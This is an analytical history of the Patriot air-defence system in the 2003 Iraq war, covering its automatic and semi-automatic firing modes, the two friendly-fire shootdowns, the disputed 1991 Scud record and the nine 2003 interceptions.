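# Missile defence against friendly fire: the Patriot tradeoff in the 2003 Iraq war

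## How a Patriot battery decides to fire

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American and Kuwaiti Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. American batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people on board.

Patriot is a truck-mounted air defence system that the US Army has fielded since the early 1980s, at first against aircraft and later also against short-range ballistic missiles. Its crews sit in a closed cabin and see their targets only as symbols on a screen. In one setting the system holds its fire until a soldier approves the shot, and in another it fires unless a soldier stops it. The batteries relied heavily on the second setting in 2003 because Iraqi missiles reached Kuwait within about three minutes of launch. Whether more human control would have spared friendly aircraft,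 and whether it would have let missiles through, depends on what the crew, the computer and the headquarters above them each do in the minutes before the battery fires.

### The battery and the people above it

A battery, or fire unit, has one radar, one engagement control station, a generator truck, a set of radio masts and up to eight launchers. It takes about 90 soldiers to run, but only the engagement control station is staffed during a battle. According to *Patriot*, a reference page by the Washington think tank CSIS, a tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, a tactical control assistant works the launch controls, and a third soldier keeps in touch with headquarters and the other batteries.

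A single radar searches for, tracks and identifies targets and guides the missiles, jobs that older systems split among several radars. It covers only a sector of the sky, so planners have to point each battery at the expected threat. The launchers stand apart and receive commands from the control station by fibre-optic cable, with radio as a backup. A launcher holds four PAC-2 interceptors, which explode near the target, or sixteen of the smaller PAC-3s, which hit it directly. GEM missiles are improved PAC-2s.

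Battalion headquarters runs the air battle from a similar cabin, where a tactical director and an assistant can control up to six Patriot batteries. They sit at two consoles, with a panel between them showing the state of every battery. Above the battalion there is usually an Army air defence brigade, and above that the Air Force. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the Tornado loss, describes the 2003 arrangement. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence. The land commander, in Kuwait, held operational command of the Army's batteries. Giving the air commander final authority makes sense, since most of the aircraft overhead were his and his staff knew their routes.

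Engagement authority, the right to order a shot, can rest with the battery, the battalion or an Air Force controller. Commanders loosen or tighten it through three standing orders. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" it may fire only on a formal order or in self-defence. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), the field manual for Patriot officers, told them to expect tight central control whenever friendly air forces dominated the air. It said this was meant to prevent fratricide, the killing of one's own side.

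Even under the strictest of these orders, a battery under attack may fire in self-defence without asking permission. The rule exists largely because of anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions. A battery has only one radar, its launchers are useless without it, and permission to fire that arrives a minute late can't protect the radar or the crew beside it. But the rule depends entirely on the battery correctly identifying what is coming at it, and the crew that shot down the Tornado was acting within the rule.

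A battery can also lose its links to the rest of the force. Data links let it share the battalion's picture of the sky. If they fail, the crew depends on voice reports for information from outside the battery. If voice contact fails too, the crew has only its own radar and may be authorised to fire only in self-defence.

### One engagement, from detection to intercept

The crew often receives warning of a ballistic missile attack before the battery's own radar detects anything. Satellites, ships or other radars detect the launch, the warning passes down through headquarters, and a lamp on the crew's status panel turns red. When the battery's radar then detects an object, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of that object. Most tracks represent a real aircraft or missile, but a false track represents nothing real or has the wrong label.

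Next the computer classifies the track, mostly by how it moves. A tactical ballistic missile burns its motor briefly, then falls very fast along an arc. An aircraft flies slower and can turn. An anti-radiation missile flies fast and directly at the radar. The computer compares the track's speed, height and path with criteria that programmers wrote long before, and labels it accordingly. The Ministry of Defence found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles in 2003 were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide.

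The label a Patriot system gives a target determines which rules of engagement apply, how long the crew believes it has, and whether the computer may launch on its own. In both of the 2003 shootdowns the label was wrong. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records that the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a tactical ballistic missile. The Army brought in John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, to study the human side of the two losses.

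The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's automatic responder, or transponder, should answer with the right code. Two of IFF's five modes matter here. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq, and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a friendly aircraft is also silent if its transponder has failed or the battery never loaded its code. Patriot nevertheless included the lack of a reply among the characteristics that marked a track as a hostile missile. A pilot with a broken transponder therefore lost his best protection and was more likely to be classified as a missile, possibly without knowing it.

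The computer works out which hostile tracks threaten the places the battery has orders to defend and in what order to engage them. It also shows the crew where an interceptor launched at that moment would meet each target. An operator can check or override these results by repeating the IFF query, calling up a track's flight history, changing its identity by hand or dropping it.

If the decision is to fire, the computer picks a launcher and sends the command. The crew can have it fire one interceptor and check the result, or fire two in quick succession. The radar finds the interceptor in flight and steers it towards the target. In the last stretch, a PAC-2 picks up radar energy reflected off the target and relays it to the ground, where the computer works out the final corrections. A PAC-3 carries its own small radar for this, so it can lock on to whatever it finds near the predicted point,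 which could be a real aircraft if the track was false.

For a few seconds after launch, the crew can still stop an interceptor. The U.S. Army manual lists three override buttons. "Hold fire" destroys an interceptor in flight. "Cease fire" prevents further launches at the target but does not affect an interceptor already in flight. "Engage hold" prevents the computer from automatically launching at a particular track, so it is useful only before launch.

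### Approving a shot and objecting to one

Patriot's two operating modes, semi-automatic and automatic, work in much the same way until the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires at a qualifying target unless an operator halts it, so a crew that does nothing because of doubt, distraction or confusion allows a launch. Writers on automation describe the operator as "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" in automatic mode. CSIS describes Patriot as needing human action for the final launch decision, but this is true only of semi-automatic mode.

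In semi-automatic mode a person must approve each shot, but his approval adds very little if his only information is the label the computer has given the track. People can contribute knowledge from outside the system, such as the return routes of friendly aircraft, a call from battalion, or a feeling that the track is behaving oddly for a missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, sees this kind of context as the human part of the decision. He also warns that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode is selected.

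In automatic mode, an alert crew can still use the override buttons, but it must notice the mistake and act before the computer acts. Hawley complains that the mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the engagement other than by stopping it.

A battery can treat different kinds of target differently. The 1997 manual told officers to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because the operator has very little time once the system has classified a target as one. For aircraft, the Army's original guidance had been to stay out of automatic mode. A ballistic missile is fast, and nothing friendly is supposed to fly like one, so the gain from speed is large and the risk of a mix-up looks small. An aircraft is slower and quite likely to be friendly, and there is usually time to check again or ask an Air Force controller, who may know whether it is.

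Anti-radiation missiles, like ballistic missiles, leave a crew little time to react, but a fast jet descending towards a base near the battery can look much like an anti-radiation missile. The main thing that set these missiles apart in 2003 was the rules, which let a crew that saw one coming fire in self-defence, without the outside check that would normally protect an aircraft.

These separate settings protect friendly aircraft only if the computer classifies them correctly. If it mistakes a jet for a ballistic missile, it applies the ballistic missile settings, including automatic launch, even when a person controls shots at aircraft.

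Each launcher has its own setting and can fire only when it is switched from standby to ready, which the 1997 manual calls "operate". Commanders can therefore leave the battery in automatic mode, with the radar tracking and the computer ranking targets, and keep the launchers in standby as a crude safeguard against firing. But if the computer already holds a track that qualifies for engagement, bringing a launcher to ready in automatic mode amounts to an order to fire at it, even if the officer who gave the order only wanted to be prepared. According to Hawley, the engagement that killed the F/A-18's pilot began this way.

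### Two ways to be wrong

A Patriot battery can fail to fire at a real missile, or it can fire at a friendly aircraft. A related error is firing at a false track, which has no real object behind it. This may waste only an interceptor, unless an aircraft is in the way.

The two errors pull against each other, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a track is a real missile. Let M be the harm that a shot would prevent if it is one, and F the harm of the shot if the track is a friendly aircraft. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Firing is the better bet when

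p > F / (F + M).

If letting a missile through would be as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the crew should fire only when the target is more likely than not to be a missile. If a missile landing on a crowded camp would be nine times as bad as losing the aircraft, the threshold falls to one in ten, and a commander who accepts that figure accepts many mistaken shots. The harm that firing prevents is smaller than it first appears, because some missiles would land in empty desert and some interceptors miss. Crews do not do this calculation at the console, but classification criteria, rules of engagement and the choice of mode all set such a threshold in advance, even if nobody writes it down.

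With several minutes to decide, a battery can usually tell whether a track is a friendly aircraft or a missile, because the radar collects more returns, the object turns or keeps falling, or somebody at battalion recognises it. By then p, the probability that the track is a missile, is close to zero or one, and almost any sensible threshold for firing gives the right answer. With only a few seconds, a fair number of friendly aircraft and missiles still look alike, and any threshold will get some of them wrong. Lowering it means shooting at more friendly aircraft, and raising it means letting more missiles land.

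The crew has only part of a missile's flight in which to decide whether to fire. Some of the flight passes before the radar detects the missile, and the interceptor needs some of it to climb and meet the missile at a safe distance. In the Tornado engagement the crew had about one minute. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same wait could have allowed it to destroy the battery's radar.

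Data links, working transponders and tighter criteria for classifying targets reduce the risk of both shooting down friendly aircraft and letting enemy missiles through. The inquiry thought the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Programmers could have made that change before the war without reducing the time the crew had to decide.

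## How automatic operation became normal, 1984 to March 2003

When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. By March 2003, automatic mode was the normal way to fight ballistic missiles, largely because of the six-week Gulf War in 1991.

### A mode borrowed from nuclear defence

Raytheon won the contract to develop Patriot in 1967. The version that reached American units in the mid-1980s could shoot down aircraft and helicopters but not missiles, according to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the 1991 Gulf War. Semi-automatic mode suited this job. The computer gave the crew only somewhat more help than the Army's older Hawk system had.

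The engagement logic in automatic mode was reportedly adapted from Safeguard, the first American defence against long-range nuclear missiles, which the Army operated briefly in the 1970s. Once an officer gave Safeguard permission to begin, its computers ran most of the battle. The evidence for this link is one conversation Hawley remembered having with an engineer at Patriot's main contractor, though Hawley was close to the programme and worked on studies of it from the late 1970s.

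That was reasonable in a nuclear war at the edge of space, where F (the harm of hitting a friend) was close to zero and M (the harm of missing a warhead) was enormous, so it made sense to fire at almost anything. Patriot fights lower down, in air it shares with friendly aircraft, where the computer is much more likely to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies found the engagement logic too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

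The studies supported the view that automatic mode should not be the standard way to fight, at least against aircraft, and the first guidance to crews followed them. Some people in the Army still wanted it to be the standard. The Army kept the mode because the logic already existed and some Cold War emergency might call for it.

### Scuds and the switch to automatic

Because Soviet-designed missiles were spreading, the Army worked from 1984 on software that would let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles. In a 1986 test in New Mexico, a Patriot intercepted one of the Army's own Lance missiles. The test showed that Patriot could knock such a missile off course but would probably not destroy the warhead. The first units had the new software in 1988. Only three of a better interceptor, the PAC-2, existed when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Army flew all three to Saudi Arabia,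 still stencilled "experimental", and by January 1991 the Army had 480.

Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly about 400 miles, and they came down at about six times the speed of sound. A Patriot radar picked one up in the last minutes of its flight. Less than a minute before the Scud was due to land, the computer launched two interceptors less than two seconds apart. Many Scuds also broke up as they fell, so five could appear on a crew's screen as fifteen objects. The batteries' radios often lacked the range to receive launch warnings from brigade headquarters.

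Hawley thinks the Army later trusted automatic mode far too much, but he accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and too complicated for a person to control step by step. Crews switched to automatic mode in 1991. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the batteries in both Iraq wars as fully automatic, with operators monitoring them.

### The disputed record of 1991

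At the time the switch seemed a triumph. Television viewers watched interceptors burst over Riyadh and Tel Aviv, and President George H. W. Bush praised Patriot's near-perfect performance in a televised speech at a Raytheon plant. The Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it engaged. In December 1991 it claimed success in over 80 per cent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and over 50 per cent in Israel. Its claim eventually fell to 24 destroyed warheads, according to the April 2003 Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

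Outsiders put the number much lower. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in September 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about nine per cent of the claimed intercepts. Israel thought Patriot might have shot down one missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Claims PAC-3 Success Against Iraqi Missiles*. Joseph Cirincione, who led a House committee's inquiry, said the best evidence pointed to between zero and four intercepts. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warheads.

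Part of the gap exists because the two sides counted differently. The Army counted a "mission kill" when Patriot diverted a Scud so that it did no significant damage in the defended area. Scuds were inaccurate and often did no damage anyway. Postol complained that the Army was claiming interceptions whenever a badly aimed missile came down somewhere empty.

The Army's evidence for destroyed warheads was also weak. Hildreth (1992) examined it for Congress in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. The Army could produce printouts of the radar track for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, partly because an operator under attack had to press a button to get one. A printout showed an interceptor exploding at its target in only one case. The Army relied heavily on unreliable reports of damage on the ground. In one case it recorded no damage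 where journalists had seen a Scud or its fuel tank lying in the street.

The critics' evidence also had limits. The nine per cent is only the share of claims backed by strong evidence, so the true figure could be higher. The Army argued that ordinary cameras could not capture an event as fast as an interception. This is a fair objection to Postol's method, but a weaker one where the interceptor passed hundreds of metres from the Scud. Patriot probably destroyed far fewer warheads than the Army believed in 1991, but nobody can now say how many.

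The 1991 Gulf War gave the Army great confidence in Patriot's automatic mode, but most of that confidence rested on interceptions the Army could not prove. A low number of interceptions is not in itself evidence against automatic mode, because a crew that approved every shot would have had the same interceptors and less time to use them.

### False targets and the Dhahran barracks

In the first week of the 1991 war, Patriot batteries fired at Scuds that did not exist. The Department of Defense's *Analysis of CURR Scud Incident List*, a later check of wartime reports of attacks on Saudi Arabia and the area around Kuwait, lists 46 missiles as real. It attributes another 27 reported Scuds, some of them repeat reports of the same event, to false targets created by radar interference. The first "successful" interception of the war, at Dhahran on 18 January, was one of these. A log entry for 21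 January credited batteries at Riyadh with 14 Scuds when far fewer had come, apparently because some Patriots had chased other Patriots.

The last false-target engagement on the list was on 23 January. Hildreth counts automatic launches at false targets among the faults that the Army left out when it assessed its success rate. No friendly aircraft was in the way, although Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls in which the system had misidentified aircraft while in automatic mode.

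A month later, a Patriot battery made the opposite mistake and did not fire at a Scud in the area it was covering. The Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment a soldier switched it on, and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer kept 24 binary digits and dropped the rest, which made each tick wrong by about a ten-millionth of a second. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, or more than 3.6 million ticks, and the error had grown to about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre.

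This mattered because once the radar detects an object, it next searches where the computer predicts the object will be. At Dhahran the prediction was wrong, so the radar found nothing there and the computer dropped a real missile as a false track.

Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. Israeli crews had noticed the drift two weeks earlier, and on 21 February the Army warned its batteries about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there.

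Neither fault lay in the decision to fire. Semi-automatic mode would not have helped at Dhahran, because the crew would have had no target on its screen to approve. With the false targets, an operator's approval would have helped only if he had a reason to doubt the track, such as the lack of an outside launch warning. That check might have stopped one false engagement, on 22 January, which came without a warning.

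### Warnings between the wars

In 1992 Hawley was studying automation at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school. He urged the people who developed Patriot and trained its crews to be careful with automatic mode but, by his own account, without success. He then wrote an unpublished paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. That research had found that people are bad at keeping watch when nothing happens for hours, and that they stop checking a system that is usually right. They also lose track of a situation that a computer is handling and forget skills they no longer practise. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team read the paper and told him that it had predicted everything.

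That may be a generous reading of what Hawley described as a survey of general research. His published work from the time covers remedies in more detail. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command and Control Systems*, Hawley (1994) agreed that air defence had no alternative to automation because the time for each decision was too short. He also thought little of semi-automatic mode, because he believed crews were mostly pressing keys in response to decisions the machine had already made. In his view, this gave commanders an impression of human control when there was little of it.

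Hawley wanted a simulator for testing arrangements between the two modes. In one arrangement, operators would identify some or all tracks almost by hand, then leave the computer to carry out the engagement. This would have put human effort into identification, the step that went wrong in both 2003 shootdowns. He had no evidence that it would work, and he cited research suggesting that operators with several modes to choose from can forget which one they are in. The Army's contract for the simulator ended for lack of money before the experiments began.

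Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems when air defence systems tried to tell friend from foe. He thought the developers had never made this a priority. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests found that Patriot's computer misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully correct this in later software, and the information did not reach crew training or battle procedures.

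Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000, and an exercise in April 2002 produced further simulated engagements of friendly forces. US Joint Forces Command confirmed both to Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, but did not say which mode the batteries were using or whether an operator had approved the shots, so the exercises are not evidence that automatic mode was at fault. Still, the military had seen Patriot treat friendly aircraft as targets less than a year before the invasion.

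The new PAC-3 interceptor also performed poorly in tests in 2002. The Arms Control Association counted two of five targets destroyed in four tests between February and May. Three of the seven interceptors that were supposed to fire failed to launch. The tests were about hitting targets and had little to do with identifying them, but they gave crews reason to be less certain about what the system could do.

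### The planners' case in early 2003

The officers planning the defence of Kuwait still had a serious argument for automatic mode, beginning with the weapons they thought Iraq had. The CIA's published assessment of October 2002 suggested that Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles and held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. A British government dossier from the previous month put the hidden missiles at up to 20. Iraq also had two shorter-range missiles that could reach Kuwait, the Al Samoud and the Ababil-100. United Nations inspectors had about 70 Al Samouds destroyed in March 2003, but others remained, as did the Ababil-100s. Planners had to work with the Scud and chemical estimates, which proved wrong. Iraq fired no Scuds in 2003, and American search teams found no chemical stockpile afterwards.

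The targets for Iraq's shorter-range missiles were unusually concentrated, with well over a hundred thousand troops waiting in desert camps or passing through a few ports and airfields within range. A course presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), based partly on Army material, lists 10 to 60 seconds for a crew to identify a target and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. That is up to 80 seconds of a three-minute flight, and the battery's radar covers only part of that flight. Automatic mode can't shorten the loading, but it removes most of the wait for the crew. With several missiles in the air at once, a crew that checked each one could fall too far behind to catch up. Even Hawley accepts this, and warns that operators can trust automation too little as well as too much.

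Under the previous section's rule, that firing is the better choice when p > F / (F + M), the decision depended heavily on the threat estimate. Suppose we count only lives and set F at two, the number of people in a Tornado. If every missile that got through killed 28 people, as the one at Dhahran did, a battery should fire at anything with more than a one in fifteen chance of being a missile. But Dhahran was exceptional, and its 28 deaths average about 0.6 per missile over the 46 Scuds that the Department of Defense counted in that theatre. At that figure, a battery should hold fire until the chance that the target is a missile reaches about three in four.

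The average is probably a little low, since Patriot may have stopped a few of the 46. Planners in 2003 also had good reason to expect losses closer to those at Dhahran, or far worse if one chemical warhead hit a crowded camp. If they were right about the warheads and the crowding, a very low threshold was defensible.

Expectations of Patriot also favoured automatic operation. The belief that it had stopped nearly everything in 1991 persisted despite studies that undermined it, and a commander who let a single missile into a camp would have had to explain why. Commanders therefore aimed to stop every missile. This made mistaken shots at aircraft more likely, but that danger was harder to see in advance because mistakes in exercises had killed nobody.

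This is a strong case for automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but a much weaker one for assuming, as crews learned to do, that every target the computer classified as a missile was one. Hawley describes a culture that prized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, and the Army did not correct them. The MIT presentation includes a tactical control officer's remark that Patriot "can shoot down anything that flies".

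After 1991 the Army also shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the control stations, even as software upgrades made the system more complicated. Instructors drilled crews in set routines until they could join the duty rota, and assessed them on how well they performed those routines. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley argues that the crews of 2003 did what this training and their commanders had taught them to do. Planners needed crews that would respond to a real ballistic missile quickly and without question, but the same soldiers had had very little practice in deciding that the computer was wrong.

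## Nine Iraqi missiles: the time available and the people at risk

Patriot radars kept breaking down in the harsh desert conditions until two days before the invasion, and Raytheon had to send engineers to the field to get them working. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* draws this account from a history of the war by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the headquarters above the Army's Patriot units. Iraq might have caught the batteries unprepared if it had fired early, but it waited until the invasion had started, on 20 March 2003.

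### The first attacks

At about 12.30 that afternoon Iraq fired an Ababil-100 at Camp Thunder in northern Kuwait, where an Army aviation brigade kept its aircraft. Matise (2003), in *Missile attacks on U.S. troops in Kuwait foiled*, an Army news service report, quoted a pilot on the flight line who said, "We had no warning." The first thing he saw was a Patriot interceptor going up. A second one exploded early, and for a moment he couldn't tell whether it had hit something or the Iraqi missile had landed. Then the battery fired a third, and the Iraqi missile came down short of the camp.

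Matise thought the system had automatically launched the third interceptor to make up for the one that failed. That is plausible, but nobody on the flight line could have known whether the computer or a soldier ordered the launch.

An hour later another missile headed for Kuwait City, and a Patriot battery shot that one down too. At Camp New Jersey, about 20 miles from the border, soldiers put on gas masks and ran for shelters made from shipping containers and sandbags. Some who were still in their sleeping tents got under their cots. Two of the camp's four alarms were false. Both came later that afternoon, and the division's spokesman explained that "Friendly missiles were misread." The soldiers lost a few minutes each time, but the same mistake in a Patriot control station could have led to an interceptor launch.

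A coalition spokesperson told reporters on 24 March that Patriot had destroyed six ballistic missiles, according to Boese. By 27 March, US Central Command, which ran the war, was reporting eight, the Arms Control Association noted. The ninth came within about another week. Kuwaiti and American Patriot batteries both had a part in the nine. Soldiers who were at three of the engagements left accounts of what happened and who was underneath.

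| When | Iraqi missile | Warning | Battery and interceptors fired | People underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March, about 12.30 pm | Ababil-100 | None for the pilot on the flight line | Battery D, 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery; three, one of which apparently failed | Aircrew and ground staff at Camp Thunder |
| 20 March, about 1.30 pm | Ababil-100 or Al Samoud | Siren in the camps; early warning to the battery | Probably Battery E, 2nd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery; two PAC-3s | Kuwait City and Camp Doha |
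| 27 March, morning | Al Samoud, or possibly Ababil-100 | Launch notice to the battery | Battery C, 6th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery; two | The land commander and his staff at Camp Doha |

The middle row includes "probably" because its entry is inferred from two Army accounts. *NETCOM Remembers* (Tamez Vasquez, 2021), an Army account of the signallers who served beside the Patriots, says Battery E fired the first PAC-3s ever used in combat, at a missile heading for the area just outside Camp Doha. The Army also announced that PAC-3s had gone into action for the first time on 20 March. If both are right, Battery E's target was very likely the missile bound for Kuwait City, and the division's spokesman was wrong to credit the Camp Thunder interception, an hour earlier, to PAC-3s. The spokesperson who counted six missiles on 24 March wrongly said that every Patriot fired so far had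 been a PAC-3. Batteries fired only four PAC-3s in the whole war, at two targets, and used improved PAC-2s against most of the others.

### From launch to impact

Most of Iraq's missiles flew between 100 and 150 kilometres, according to Lennox (2003), in *How Did the Patriot Perform?*, an article for the defence publisher Jane's. Simple physics gives a fair idea of how long that takes. If a missile leaves the ground at 45 degrees and then coasts, with no air in the way, it covers a distance R in the time

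T = √(2R / g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A flight of 100 kilometres takes about 143 seconds and one of 150 kilometres about 175. This ignores the powered phase at the start, which adds some seconds. A flatter path takes less time. At a launch angle of θ the formula becomes T = √(2R tan θ / g), so a missile fired at 35 degrees covers 150 kilometres in about 146 seconds. Three minutes was therefore near the top of the range, and some missiles had closer to two and a half.

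The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose a battery wants to meet the missile 10 kilometres up, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there. Both figures are illustrative, though a high interception mattered in 2003 because commanders feared chemical warheads. The last column of the table below gives the latest time the battery could fire, counted from the Iraqi launch.

| Distance | Case | Flight time | Peak height | Latest moment to fire |
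|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km | FROG-7 rocket near its maximum range | 119 s | 17.5 km | 84 s |
| 100 km | Short end of Lennox's range | 143 s | 25 km | 112 s |
| 130 km | Basra to Camp Doha, roughly | 163 s | 32.5 km | 134 s |
| 150 km | Long end of Lennox's range | 175 s | 37.5 km | 147 s |

The FROG-7 was an old, unguided Soviet rocket. The Army's 32nd Command estimated that a battery had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one, which is close to the figure in the table. It thought decisions that fast called for more experience, and recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of Patriot batteries.

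The MIT course slides allow a crew up to 80 seconds. A crew that took all 80 would have had to begin about half a minute after launch against an Iraqi missile fired from 100 kilometres away, nearly a minute after launch against one from Basra, and almost at once against a FROG at full range. This is the slowest case, and a crew that identified its target in 10 seconds would have had 50 more seconds. Still, these are short times for people who also had to notice that something was wrong with a track.

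A battery that intercepts a missile at 5 kilometres instead of 10 gains some seconds before it must fire, but more of the warhead's contents will fall on the people it is defending.

### Warning the troops and warning the crew

Troops needed warning of a launch to put on masks and reach a bunker, and they could use it until impact. Patriot crews needed it to be at the console and looking in the right direction. It also helped them check tracks, because a track that matches a reported launch is much less likely to be false.

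Troops often got very little warning. The Third Infantry Division, which led the advance on Baghdad, recorded in its after-action report that it received no digital warning when Iraq fired its first missiles at Kuwait City and at the 101st Airborne Division's assembly area. The division had a good data link and regularly followed more than 100 aircraft on it at once. But satellite reports of a launch first went to a ground station, which had to identify the missile and release the information to the network, and Iraq's missiles could land before it did so. The division's only warning of the whole campaign came from listening to an Air Force satellite radio channel.

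Staff Sgt. Albert Huerta, a signaller, told Tamez Vasquez about an attack that came while he was inside Camp Doha. The alarm sounded, he got to a bunker and put on his mask, and less than ten seconds later a Patriot launched from the site next door.

The batteries seem to have done somewhat better. Captain Aaron Montgomery, who commanded Battery E, thanked the signallers for the extra links to headquarters that let his crew receive early warning. But the U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) found that nobody had emphasised connecting the Patriots in Kuwait to the services' joint data network, even though Patriot would probably be the only system to detect short-range missiles.

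A battery's own radar may be the only sensor that sees a missile, so the lack of an outside report is little evidence of a false alarm, and a rule against firing without one would sometimes stop a crew from shooting at a real missile. The other Patriot batteries and their headquarters therefore had the most useful second opinion, and the paper found that Army officers had worked out how to fit the battalions' defences together "on the fly".

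### Camp Doha, 27 March

Camp Doha, an American base on the edge of Kuwait City, housed the headquarters of the coalition land campaign. On the morning of 27 March, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the ground commander, was in the war room with other senior officers for the daily battle update when Iraq launched a missile from just north of Basra. Assuming a simple ballistic arc, its flight would have lasted about two and three-quarter minutes.

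According to Tamez Vasquez, McKiernan told the room to stay calm, carry on with the briefing and "let PATRIOT take care of it". Colonel Charles Anderson, chief of staff of the 32nd Command, was there and recalled that people had so much confidence in the system that nobody moved. They heard the walls rumble as two interceptors left a battery across the street, and then a loud explosion. Pieces of metal fell on the headquarters roof, and Anderson called it "a high-five moment".

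Outside, Captain Craig Schlozman, who commanded the battery, watched an interceptor leave its canister, make one sharp turn and climb. He remembered hearing it hit within three or four seconds. The real interval must have been longer, since sound takes about three seconds to travel one kilometre and the interceptor first had to reach the missile. He described the engagement as textbook, starting with a notice that Iraq had launched, so in this case the crew had outside warning before it fired.

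The Army's air defenders later traced the missile's path and found that it would have landed on or near the building. *CNN Patriots Saved Allied HQ* (2003), a Military.com post that quotes CNN's report, adds that they located the launch site within minutes and that two A-10 attack aircraft already near Basra destroyed the launcher. CNN identified the missile as an Al Samoud, but a Central Command spokesman had called all the missiles fired at Kuwait Ababil-100s, so the type is not quite settled.

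CNN (2003) promoted its documentary from inside the war room as the story of "the missile attack that almost wiped it all out". That is probably too strong. Iraq's missiles were inaccurate, but this doesn't undermine the Army's estimate that the missile would have landed "near" the war room, because radar had tracked its path. The weakness is in the word "near", since a warhead of very roughly 300 kilograms can wreck a building with a direct hit but may do little to people indoors a few hundred metres away. Even so, the missile was heading towards a single building that held the officers running the invasion, a week into the war. Of the nine interceptions, this one is the most likely to have mattered to the campaign as well as to the people beneath it.

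Debris from the interception landed on the headquarters roof. If the warhead had been chemical, some of the agent might have landed there too, and the officers in the room had no way to know that the warhead wasn't chemical.

### Nine for nine

Anderson wrote that, after the war, "The critics concerns over Patriot lethality should be forever silenced." In October 2003 Lieutenant General Joseph Cosumano, who headed the Army's missile defence command, told reporters that the data showed hits on all nine missiles. "You can almost see the breakup," he said. He did not release the data, and *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that Central Command would decide when to do so. The claims made in 1991 gave outsiders reason to want more evidence than his statement.

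The best public check came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Its task force studied the war from August 2003 to June 2004. It judged eight of the nine engagements successes, because enough sensors other than Patriot's own had observed them, and the ninth a probable success. The U.S. Army had announced a month earlier, in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), that all nine interceptions destroyed the missile.

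The Board's verdict is much stronger evidence than anything the Army had in 1991, but the full report is classified. The task force heard from the Army office that runs the Patriot programme and from Raytheon, which makes the system, as well as from people with less at stake, such as the Center for Naval Analyses. Major General Stanley Green, head of the Army's air defence centre, told Stars and Stripes that the Army had taken care over data this time because the last war's record had been controversial. That care improved the evidence, but the earlier controversy also gave the people compiling it a strong reason to want a good score.

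I see no strong reason to doubt eight or nine successes, but it is harder to infer from them how likely the system was to stop the next missile. A system that stops only 72 per cent of missiles still has about a one in twenty chance of stopping nine in a row, so the record is compatible with a success rate well below perfect. Firing more than one interceptor at each target also raises the success rate. If each interceptor worked 70 per cent of the time and failures were independent, a pair would stop a missile 91 per cent of the time, and the chance of stopping nine in a row would be about two in five. Single interceptors did fail, as when one blew up over Camp Thunder.

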